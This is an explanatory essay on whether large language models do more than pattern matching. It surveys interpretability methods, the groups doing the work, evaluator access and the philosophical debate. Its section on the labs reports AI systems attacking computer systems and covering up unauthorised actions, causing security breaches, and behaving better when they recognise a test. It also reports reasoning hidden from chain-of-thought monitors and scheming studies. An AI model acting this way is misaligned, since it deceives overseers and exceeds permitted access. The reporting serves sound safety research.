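# Pattern Recognition and Cognition in Large Neural Networks: The Research Groups and Their Evidence

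## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (word or word fragment) that could come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train them mainly on next-token prediction, which means guessing the next token from the start of a passage. Nobody programs in the grammar of English or the rules of algebra, yet the models write grammatical prose. Keller and Eisenmann point out in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) that by 2025 some had also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

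People disagree about what this training produces in the network. It might be a vast store of facts about which words tend to follow which, or something closer to what psychologists find in animals and people, internal states that stand for things and that the system uses to work out what to do. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes the choice in roughly these terms and argues that at least some model behaviour depends on such internal states. The answer matters outside philosophy because if a model only looks things up, its success on a test mostly reflects how closely the test resembles the training text, and there is little reason to expect the same success elsewhere.

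### Predicting words by counting

Some language models are stores of word statistics. One small enough to fit on a page can be made by counting which word follows which in just three training sentences: "The key is small", "The keys are small" and "The cabinet is old".

| Word | Words that follow it (count) |
|---|---|
| the | key (1), keys (1), cabinet (1) |
| key | is (1) |
| keys | are (1) |
| cabinet | is (1) |
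| is | small (1), old (1) |
| are | small (1) |

This is a bigram model, the simplest useful member of the n-gram family. To turn counts into predictions, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, divide the count of a pair by the count of its first word:

P(next word | last word) = C(last word, next word) / C(last word)

After "is", the table gives "small" and "old" a probability of one half each. After "keys", it gives "are" a probability of 1, which is correct English. It can also produce "The key is old", which is not in its data, so producing new sentences is only weak evidence that a model does more than count.

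Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", the table uses only the last word, "cabinet". In its data "is" always follows "cabinet", so it gives "is" a probability of 1, although English requires "are". Counting more pairs will not fix this, because the verb must agree with "keys", which is outside the table's one-word window.

A wider window helps a little. A model that counts five-word sequences could get the verb right if somebody had already written "keys to the cabinet are", but a slightly longer phrase pushes "keys" out of range. Jurafsky uses a harder case in teaching: "The computer which I had just put into the machine room … crashed". Counting whole sentences doesn't work either, because people keep inventing new ones, and Jurafsky and Martin note that even the entire web is too small to give good counts for them. The cabinet example comes from *The Emergence and Sparsification of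 a Syntactic Circuit* by Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), who chose subject-verb agreement because the subject can stand any distance from its verb, so no model with a fixed window can handle every case.

### From prompt to next token

The transformer, the design behind modern language models, has no such narrow window. Suppose the prompt is again "The keys to the cabinet" and the model is Pythia-1b, a 16-layer model from an open family that researchers built for study.

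A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens. It usually keeps common words whole but splits rarer ones in odd places. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which one common tokeniser splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model then replaces each token with a vector, which in Pythia-1b is a list of 2,048 numbers learned in training. The prompt is now five vectors, one for each position.

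Each vector is the start of a residual stream, a running total that every layer takes as input and adds to. In the standard design a layer makes two additions:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads (eight in Pythia-1b), and each head computes a "query", a "key" and a "value" vector at every position. The key vector is unrelated to the word "keys" in the sentence. To update the vector at "cabinet", a head compares the query there with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the value vectors in those proportions. If "keys" gets a high weight, the head moves information about "keys" to "cabinet". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately, passing the vector through thousands of simple units called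 neurons and adding the result back.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get one score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. If the system picks "are", it appends the token to the prompt and repeats the process. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. They change with every prompt, while the weights, which are the entries of the matrices, stay fixed after training.

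So a transformer can carry the information that "keys" is plural to the position where it predicts the verb, but we can't tell from the architecture alone whether a particular model does this.

### Objective, learning process and mechanism

The remark that language models are "just statistics" runs together three things.

There is the training objective, the score that training tries to improve. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in model reasoning, gives the usual form:

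loss = − Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

This objective is statistical, and the sum runs over the training text. A model that gives the actual next token a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to its loss, and one that gives it a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

Models learn through gradient descent, an algorithm that calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the loss, moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this on the next batch of text. For most current models, the phrase "trained only to predict text" is accurate only for the first stage of training. Keller and Eisenmann describe further rounds in which developers tune a model to follow instructions, to give answers that human raters prefer, and to write out its reasoning before it answers.

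The mechanism is the computation that a network performs with its trained weights. Nobody designs it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

The training objective does not determine which mechanism a model learns, because the loss depends only on the output probabilities. Two systems could both give "are" a probability of 0.9 after "The keys to the cabinet", one by storing a copy of the phrase and the other by finding the subject and matching the verb to it. Their losses on this text would be identical, and would differ only on a phrase that nobody has written before. It is an empirical question which of them gradient descent will produce.

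Yao and colleagues followed Pythia-1b through training and tested it on pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". It got 99.0% of the pairs right at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end, step 143,000. The objective never changed and the behaviour changed little, but the model came to rely on different attention heads. At first, two heads in layer 15 carried the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important. The group also examined ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model, and in every run the three leading heads at the end were not the same three as at step 2,000. Knowing only the objective, nobody could have predicted which heads the model would use or that they would change.

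Philosophers reach a similar conclusion by another route. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask the reader to imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why the baseball model can name pitchers but is useless on how to whisk an egg. The explanation depends on what each model has learned. The three philosophers separate this point from the better-known charge that models are "stochastic parrots", which concerns meaning. They also argue that later training makes a model more than a token predictor, just as Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner, became a toy once its makers started refining it as one. Perhaps it does, but this argument seems weaker for present purposes because a change in what something is for does not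 show how it works inside.

Keller and Eisenmann add an analogy with evolution, in which the simple requirements to survive and reproduce led animals to defend territories and form social bonds. The analogy counters the claim that a simple objective must produce simple processing, but it is not evidence that any given model's processing is sophisticated. To find such evidence, researchers have to examine the network's internals.

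### Looking inside, with one sentence

A **representation** is a pattern of activation that carries information about something and that later computation can use. When a model processes "The keys to the cabinet", its activations at "keys" differ from those it would have had at "key". If later layers use that difference to choose the verb, the model represents grammatical number. Yetman illustrates why use matters with a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the ink available at the printing works. The map does not represent the ink, because it guides nobody's behaviour with respect to ink. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly argues that what a representation does depends partly on the later parts of the system that use it.

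A **feature** is a direction in activation space that stands for one recognisable property, such as "plural". Projecting an activation onto that direction gives a single number that measures how strongly the feature is present. Researchers use directions instead of single neurons because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, mention a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both lipstick and wild boars. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons. Researchers separate the features with a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. Solinsky and Pakhomov used one to find features for plural nouns and upcoming plural verbs in Pythia-70M, a very small model. The corresponding singular features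 had less effect on the verb, which suggests to them that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default.

A **probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. For example, they can train it on the activations at many nouns, labeled "singular" or "plural", and then test it on new nouns. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) used probes to study BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanked-out words instead of continuing a text, in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*. Their probes removed nearly all uncertainty about the number of both nouns and verbs in every layer.

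That high score shows only that the information is there, and the model may not use it. Lasri and colleagues also trained a probe on nouns and verbs together, and it too scored near the maximum. Erasing the directions this probe relied on made BERT's agreement worse when they did it at the noun, but had little effect at the blank where the verb belonged. Solinsky and Pakhomov likewise report that only some of the features that mark plural nouns in Pythia-70M affect the verb. A probe could also read number from the features that don't.

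An **intervention** closes much of this gap. Researchers change an activation while the model is running and watch what happens to the output. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, found up to eight directions in BERT's 768-dimensional activations that separate singular from plural subjects, and then edited the activations along them:

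edited activation = activation − α × (its part along the number directions)

The edit erases grammatical number when α = 1 and pushes the activation across to the opposite number when α is 2 or more. BERT chose the right verb 91.7% of the time before the edit, but chose the wrong verb 84.6% of the time after a strong edit at every position in layer 8.

If the edit had only damaged the network, accuracy should have dropped to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between "is" and "are". It fell far below that, which means that later layers processed the edited activations as those of a subject with the other number. The edited directions also appear to carry little besides number. When Hao and Linzen made the same kind of edit to words that are neither nouns nor verbs, BERT predicted those words as well as before, while edits along eight random directions made its predictions for them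 far worse.

Interventions also have weaknesses. Hao and Linzen used sentences with a uniform pattern, and they concede that a failed edit would not prove that BERT lacks a linear code for grammatical number, since the method might have missed it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that an edit can activate a pathway the model does not normally use.

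A **circuit** is a set of connected components that together carry out one identifiable computation. Yao and colleagues describe a circuit for subject-verb agreement in the fully trained Pythia-1b, with 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons respond strongly to plurals at the subject's position. The attention head, in layer 13, carries the subject's grammatical number to the last position, where the other eight neurons raise or lower the probability of each verb form.

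They tested it with two interventions, measuring the logarithm of the ratio between the right verb's probability and the wrong verb's. This averaged 3.48 in the unmodified model. When they replaced the circuit's activations with averages, it fell by 78%, to 0.76. Then they kept the prompt but inserted the circuit's activations from the partner sentence, which has "keys" in place of "key" or the reverse. The average fell to −2.29, meaning that the wrong verb for the prompt was now on average more probable. Changing the noun itself gives −3.48, so the swap produced 83% of the effect of changing the noun. Almost all of the head's contribution was along one of the 256 directions in its output.

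The circuit is only part of the mechanism. Yao and colleagues pruned it partly by hand, found a second head that also carries grammatical number, and report that the circuit fails on sentences with an added adverb. But it does work on relative clauses and Wikipedia sentences, which memorised phrases would not explain. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) had earlier found that Pythia-70M uses largely the same components for agreement across a relative clause as across a phrase like "to the cabinet".

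This evidence rules out the table of word pairs as an explanation for agreement, but it does not prove that the mechanism is a fully general rule of grammar. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) examines errors of agreement attraction, where a nearby noun of the wrong number causes the verb to take the wrong form, and treats them as a possible sign that models use specific patterns or surface heuristics. Pythia-1b's remaining errors are of this type. People make such errors too, so the errors alone do not show that a rule is missing.

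### Emergent abilities and the evidence about them

An **emergent ability** is one that is absent or near chance in some models and present in others that are larger or have had more training. Writers often leave it unclear whether they are comparing models by size or by amount of training.

To study emergence with size, researchers compare separate networks. Keller and Eisenmann cite a test in which a burglar asks where an expensive item is. GPT-4 consistently suggested pointing to the wrong room, while an older GPT-3 model failed to deceive even in simple scenarios. They acknowledge that size may not explain the difference, since the training data and methods had also changed. A clean comparison needs models that differ only in size.

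Researchers study emergence with training time by testing copies of a single network saved during training, called checkpoints. At step 512, every Pythia model that Yao and colleagues studied got less than 2% of the agreement pairs right. By step 2,000, the median across the ten smaller runs was 96.9%. The early scores are far below chance because a pair counts only if both verbs are right, and the models at that stage always preferred the singular. An ability can be emergent in this sense without requiring a large model. Agreement appears abruptly during training, but even Pythia-70M learns it.

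The evidence comes from people who observe different things. Philosophers and cognitive scientists argue over what would count as more than statistics. Some researchers track checkpoints to see when abilities appear. Others train small networks on tasks with known rules, so they can check the networks' internal workings against those rules. Others intervene in production models, meaning those that companies offer or use, to see which internal states change the output. Behavioural testers see only questions and answers. Fine-tuning experiments show how far the effects of narrow extra training spread, and incident reports record what models did in real use, usually without showing the cause.

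## Who studies this and what each group can see

What a group can learn about a model depends first on the access the model's owner allows. Yao and colleagues could follow the agreement circuit through training because EleutherAI, the non-profit lab that built the Pythia models, had published the models' checkpoints and training data. Nobody outside Anthropic can do the same with Claude unless Anthropic agrees.

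Most people can only send a model text and read the reply. Some outside testers also see the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which companies often shorten for the public. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as those in Alibaba's Qwen family, and then read and edit its activations. The download rarely includes the training data or earlier checkpoints, though Pythia and the Olmo models from the non-profit institute Ai2 are unusual in having both. The companies that train the most capable models have all of this for their own systems, plus records of what the models did in use.

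### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI

Researchers at all three companies study the insides of their own models, work they call mechanistic interpretability. For years its most ambitious aim was to reverse-engineer whole networks by breaking them into understandable parts and explaining how the parts produce behaviour. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from that aim.

DeepMind's interpretability team was the first to change its approach. On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had switched to what they call a pragmatic approach, partly because they were disappointed with sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 on these, hoping to get a readable version of any activation. They improved the standard scores, which measure how closely the autoencoder's output matches the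 real activation, but the match was still imperfect and they couldn't tell from the better scores how much more they understood.

Nanda and colleagues learned more by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks. They had predicted that a probe built on autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. Autoencoders were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals that mark whether a model can recall facts about a given person or place. The team also lists obstacles to full reverse-engineering. When researchers disable a component, the rest of the network can compensate, which makes the result harder to interpret. Newer models also spread their work over long reasoning and repeated use of outside tools.

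The other reason was that the models had become more interesting to study. When Anthropic ran its usual tests for misalignment (behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions) on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. A team at Anthropic under Jack Lindsey took a direction in activation space from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it while the model ran, much as Hao and Linzen edited grammatical number in BERT, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

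Nanda and colleagues treat this as a model for their own projects. They say a team should pick a practical goal, find a task on today's models that can stand in for it, and try the simplest method before inventing a new one. They admit that a stand-in can mislead, since a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would score well but miss strategic deception. They add that the hard part in the Sonnet case is verifying that the edit acted on the model's awareness of the test and did not just have side effects.

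This approach is more useful for safety work than for finding out what kind of processing goes on inside a model. Nanda and colleagues consider it a strength of the Sonnet edit that it worked even though the researchers understood very little of what was happening in the network. That is a good reason to use the approach, but a team that stops there has shown that an internal direction affects behaviour, but not how.

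Some readers objected to the whole way of choosing projects. In the Alignment Forum discussion of the post, one critic argued that nobody could have forecast the practical uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, and that researchers who insist on practical results within ten years will steer away from such discoveries. Another commenter answered that most progress comes from small improvements. A long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability thought the disappointing results were entirely foreseeable. The DeepMind team calls full reverse-engineering one bet among several and does not ask others to give it up. Its argument is about where one more researcher would do the most good.

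Anthropic's interpretability team changed its focus a year later, on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly pursued a long-term effort to understand networks fully by decomposing them into parts. The team now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misalignment that a model does not put into words, find the root causes of unwanted behaviour, and do basic research on model cognition and on how the effects of training generalise.

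The first of these follows from a worry that if a model works out more of its answer internally, people who read its chain of thought will catch fewer problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The interest in root causes comes from a more immediate need to explain why Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey's team has helped investigate several such incidents, including one during cyber testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

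Anthropic describes recent studies of emotion concepts, an internal workspace for unspoken thoughts, and a method that trains Claude to turn its own activations into readable text. A separate alignment team examines behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, that team also develops the persona the company wants Claude to have, so the same team shapes Claude's conduct and reports on it.

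In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described training small models with most weights held at zero, which makes the circuits easier to trace. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke several times with the interpretability company Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Altman took a particular interest in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026).

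Goodfire reportedly turned down the acquisition because it believed it could be more valuable on its own, but it will still work inside OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's description of the arrangement, under which Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals to monitor and debug training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of them.

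### Goodfire, universities and small non-profits

Goodfire has product lines for language models and for the life sciences, and it publishes research on its own website. Its current research programme goes against the trend at the large laboratories. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay labelled a "working hypothesis", argues that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly, without first rewriting its activations with a sparse autoencoder, and that the outlook for understanding whole networks is far better than the field had feared. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested the idea on an open-weight Qwen model and report that most of its neurons have one main function.

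Ai2 publishes the data and code for the later stages of Olmo's training, including the stage that uses examples of better and worse answers. According to Ai2, Goodfire used the data and code to predict how the model's behaviour would change, trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples, and test fixes. If only the model's weights were public, researchers could observe the same unwanted behaviour but would have no training examples to trace it to.

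University groups mostly use open-weight models or small networks that they train themselves, and they usually publish papers. Much of what the companies now do started in these groups. Barez and colleagues describe how, from 2016 to 2019, language researchers used probes to catalogue what networks encode, while another community working on images looked for meaningful neurons. The two had little contact at first and later came together under the name mechanistic interpretability.

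David Bau, now at Northeastern University, was among those who found early on that single neurons in image networks line up with recognisable concepts. The Northeastern group later studied how language models store facts, and built a shared service that lets outsiders run interventions on large open-weight models. Mor Geva's group at Tel Aviv University studies how the layers of a transformer store and retrieve knowledge. Tigges and colleagues cite Geva's 2021 and 2022 papers among the studies that continued to examine neurons as a meaningful unit, although other researchers had found neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. Fazl Barez at Oxford has studied how small models add whole numbers and, in the 2026 survey, whether understanding how models work internally makes them safer.

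Several small non-profits have each focused on one problem. Timaeus has studied how structure forms in a network during training by measuring how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. Simplex has trained small transformers on data from known random processes and looked for the state of the process in their activations. Truthful AI has fine-tuned models on narrow tasks and examined what else changed. Eleos AI has asked whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, and how far to trust what they say about themselves.

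### Outside evaluators and negotiated access

Evaluators are organisations that test other people's models. Until recently they worked mostly from the outside, sending prompts to a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this testing is too late and too limited. A model can do harm inside the company long before release. The danger also depends on the company's own monitoring, which outsiders can't judge by prompting the model. Models that recognise a test may also behave differently in it.

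In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommended that such assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months.

OpenAI's first arrangements are more modest. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce is a non-profit that studies model behaviour and builds tools for doing so. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026), its staff get six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They may read raw chains of thought, a selection of OpenAI's internal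 tests for deception and similar behaviour, and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. OpenAI decides whether they can see more. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's, and plans a fuller assessment for early 2027.

Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, where a model covertly works against its developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. They will check whether training rewards scheming, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it. The first stage gives them selected training checkpoints and training data, which outside testers have rarely had for a model of this kind.

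METR, a non-profit known for measuring the length of tasks AI agents can complete, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. It can sample checkpoints from the run and read the monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed access. In October 2026, METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's report on the risks of its models. The UK AI Security Institute also tests companies' models by agreement, sometimes before release.

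Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, welcomes the OpenAI pilots but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged on 12 September. Transluce's own account seems to support this. Still, METR's and Apollo's access to checkpoints is a real change, because it lets people outside the company investigate when in training a behaviour began.

| Group | Main question | Models it can open or test | Where it publishes |
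|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Which internal states lie behind unwanted behaviour, and how does training produce them? | Claude at every stage of training; open-weight models | Its Transformer Circuits site, research pages and system cards |
| Google DeepMind | Where does work on model internals help with practical safety problems? | Its own models; open-weight models | Online forums and papers |
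| OpenAI | Can tests and monitors catch misbehaviour during training and internal use? | Its own models at every stage | Its own websites and papers |
| Goodfire | Which parts of a network can people read directly? | Open-weight and fully open models; OpenAI models by agreement | Its own website |
| EleutherAI | How do abilities and mechanisms form during training? | Pythia and other open models | Papers, with public models and code |
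| Bau, Northeastern | Where do networks keep concepts and facts? | Open-weight models | Papers and shared tools |
| Geva, Tel Aviv | How do transformer layers store and retrieve knowledge? | Open-weight models | Papers |
| Barez, Oxford | Does understanding a model's internals make it safer? | Small and open-weight models | Papers |
| Timaeus | How does internal structure develop? | Small and open models | Papers and blog posts |
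| Simplex | Do networks track the hidden state of whatever produced their data? | Small networks it trains | Papers and blog posts |
| Truthful AI | How far do the effects of narrow training spread? | Open-weight models; company models through fine-tuning services | Papers |
| Eleos AI | Could AI systems have interests that matter morally? | Mostly company models, through their answers | Reports and papers |
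| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers? | Selected OpenAI models and checkpoints | Its own website and papers |
| METR | How capable are models, and what misbehaviour do existing checks miss? | Checkpoints from one large OpenAI run; other models by agreement | Its own website |
| Transluce | How well do a company's tests capture deception and similar behaviour? | A handful of OpenAI models; open-weight models | Its own website |
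| UK AI Security Institute | What dangerous things can models do, and do the safeguards hold? | Company models by agreement | Its own website and papers |

### Six research orientations

Groups with the same access can still want different things from it. Barez and colleagues distinguish six orientations in interpretability research by their goals, assumptions and trade-offs. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1b provides a way to compare the six orientations.

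*Ambitious* researchers want a complete account of the mechanism, so if they had a partial circuit like this one, they would look for the rest. Anthropic's long-term agenda was ambitious in this sense, and Goodfire's work on neurons is now the clearest example among the companies. *Pragmatic* researchers would ask what the known part is useful for, perhaps whether it is enough to predict or correct the model's errors, and would judge the work by how well that went. The DeepMind team is pragmatic, and so is much of what Anthropic now plans.

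The *developmental* orientation is about how models learn. Researchers who take it would be interested in the circuit because its main attention head changed during training. Timaeus studies such changes, and EleutherAI's public checkpoints let others study them too. Barez and colleagues separately list *interpretability across time*, the search for the causes of a model's behaviour. For agreement, this could mean finding the training sentences that taught the model to prefer "are" after "keys". Goodfire's work with Olmo fits here, as do Anthropic's root-cause investigations when they trace a behaviour back to training.

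*Introspective* interpretability uses models to interpret themselves. A researcher might train Pythia to describe its own activations and see whether it mentions a plural subject. Anthropic's method for turning Claude's activations into text is another example. A model trained to write good explanations could write a convincing but false one, so researchers have to compare the explanation with the effect of an intervention. Barez and colleagues devote part of their survey to checking these self-reports.

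In the *automated* orientation, AI agents do the searching. Goodfire used agents to describe neurons, then tested whether the descriptions predicted when the neurons would fire. Nobody could inspect every neuron of a large model by hand, so the ambitious programme probably can't succeed without some automation. But automation also means that one poorly understood system explains another. The survey proposes guardrails for this.

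The evaluators do not fit neatly into any of the six, since they study behaviour at least as much as internals. Apollo asks what training rewards, a question close to interpretability across time, but it can answer much of it from training records and transcripts without explaining any circuits.

### Replication, review and commercial interest

Anyone with enough computing power can download the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied and repeat their tests. Anthropic could also run those tests on Claude, but researchers at Goodfire or a university cannot check a result about Claude's activations because they do not have the weights. The companies can therefore repeat other groups' work on their own models, while claims about the most capable models are the hardest for outsiders to check.

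Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a technique that lists the words an internal activation makes a model more likely to say. They released the code and the fitted lenses, with a demonstration on an open-weight Qwen model, so outsiders can test whether the lens works on that model. A good result would make Anthropic's findings about Claude more believable, though it would not confirm any one of them. Conversely, a forum writer, testingthewaters (2026), regrets in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether Goodfire's techniques carry over to models whose architecture is secret.

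Much of this work is published without outside review. Anthropic and Goodfire publish on their own sites, and DeepMind's team announced its change of direction on a forum. Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat their update like a colleague's preliminary remarks at a lab meeting. Unreviewed work is so common that Barez and colleagues colour the citations in their chart of methods to distinguish it from formally published work. The lack of review matters less for results on open weights, because readers can rerun the experiment, than for results on closed models, where there may be no other check.

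OpenAI is the first to read assessments of itself. It can ask Transluce to remove confidential information, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gets the full version. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz also quotes a term that bars OpenAI from demanding that Apollo cut a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Both groups can tell readers when restrictions have weakened their conclusions, though readers still won't know what evidence is missing.

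Financial ties also raise questions about independence. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. Goodfire's position is more awkward because The Information describes it as backed by Anthropic, OpenAI considered buying it, and its products will sell better if customers believe that networks are readable. Mowshowitz thinks its role at OpenAI looks much like contract work. These ties don't make Goodfire's neuron results wrong, and those results, at least, are on a public model.

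The laboratories have an interest in appearing to understand and control what they sell. Anthropic acts against that interest when it publishes an account of Claude misbehaving, which is a reason to believe the incident took place. It is a weaker reason to accept the company's explanation of the cause or its estimate of how rare such incidents are, because the company holds the activations and usage records that could settle either point.

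## What would count as more than statistical pattern matching

Researchers can look at the same activations and still disagree about whether a model does more than match patterns. Experiments can settle the factual part of that disagreement. The rest comes from people using words such as "meaning" and "understanding" in different ways.

### Form without meaning

The best-known argument that language models do not understand language does not depend on how they work inside. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, start from two definitions. Form is any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language:

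M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents (what speakers want to get across), and M contains the pairs that belong together. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. The two linguists then argue:

1. Meaning links language to things outside language.
2. A language model's training data contains only form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information to learn the link.
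4. So a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

They illustrate the third premise with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages by telegraph. An octopus that is good at detecting statistical patterns taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can plausibly reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that. Then a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help her because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with the things they refer to.

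Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's assistants give usable advice, perhaps because they have seen so much text. Bender and Koller had already argued that the amount of text would not be enough. People keep thinking of new things to say, so an octopus that had not learned meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that a system without meaning can only memorise. A network that had learned a general procedure from text would not need to memorise every reply, and whether networks learn such procedures is an empirical question.

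The second premise is largely out of date. Bender and Koller applied their argument only to systems trained purely to predict strings, and they accepted that photographs or interaction could teach some aspects of meaning. Keller and Eisenmann note that many of the most powerful models now also process images and audio, and that developers tune them on human ratings. Training records are enough to show that the premise is false of such models, but not how much the extra data connects them to the world.

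In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) describe a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on probabilities of how the forms combine and without reference to meaning. Its text, they argue, has no communicative intent behind it, no model of the world and no model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Readers find the text coherent because they are used to looking for a speaker's intentions.

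Researchers can test much of this by looking inside models. Memorised phrases would not explain the agreement circuit in Pythia-1b, so the circuit already counts against the crudest version of the stitching claim. Researchers can also test whether a network has a model of the world, once they define the term. The third premise is partly testable. If a network trained only on text develops an internal state that tracks what the text describes, then the form of the text carried at least that much information.

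Editing a model's activations could not show whether it has grounding or communicative intent. Suppose researchers found a feature for bears that guides everything a model writes about bears. Bender and Koller could accept the finding and still call the feature only a reflection of meaning, as they already did with networks' grasp of which words are similar. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) makes the same distinction when it contrasts people, who infer a real fire, with models, which predict the word "fire". For intent, Bender, Gebru and colleagues suggest asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces, which is a question about institutions.

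The dispute is older than language models. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the octopus thought experiment to the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined a person with no Chinese answering Chinese messages by following a rule book, and to Stevan Harnad's comparison with learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. It says the field "remains deeply divided" on whether models understand what they read.

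### Kinds of pattern matching

Even if researchers find something more elaborate than stitching, a sceptic can call that pattern matching too, since everything a transformer does is arithmetic on lists of numbers. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, reply with the case of a doctor who must decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis of an unusual patient. Telling her that the model matches patterns doesn't help, because that is true of both its good and bad diagnoses. A 95% score on a medical benchmark doesn't help much more, since a model can reach it with shortcuts that fail on this patient. She needs to know whether the model's patterns follow the causes of the disease or only the words that tend to appear together. Queloz and Beckmann argue that a sceptic who draws this distinction has reintroduced the concept of understanding under another name.

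Their argument shows that people need the distinction. It seems less successful in showing that they need the word "understanding", because a sceptic could keep that word for people and talk instead about patterns that track structure. Philosophers disagree about whether to use such words for models. Queloz and Beckmann list Luciano Floridi and Lisa Titus among those who prefer statistical or mathematical terms, and Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever among those who use cognitive terms freely.

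In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the same two philosophers, Beckmann and Queloz, had already proposed a way to make "understanding" testable. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections and divide it into three tiers, each of which requires a different finding inside the model.

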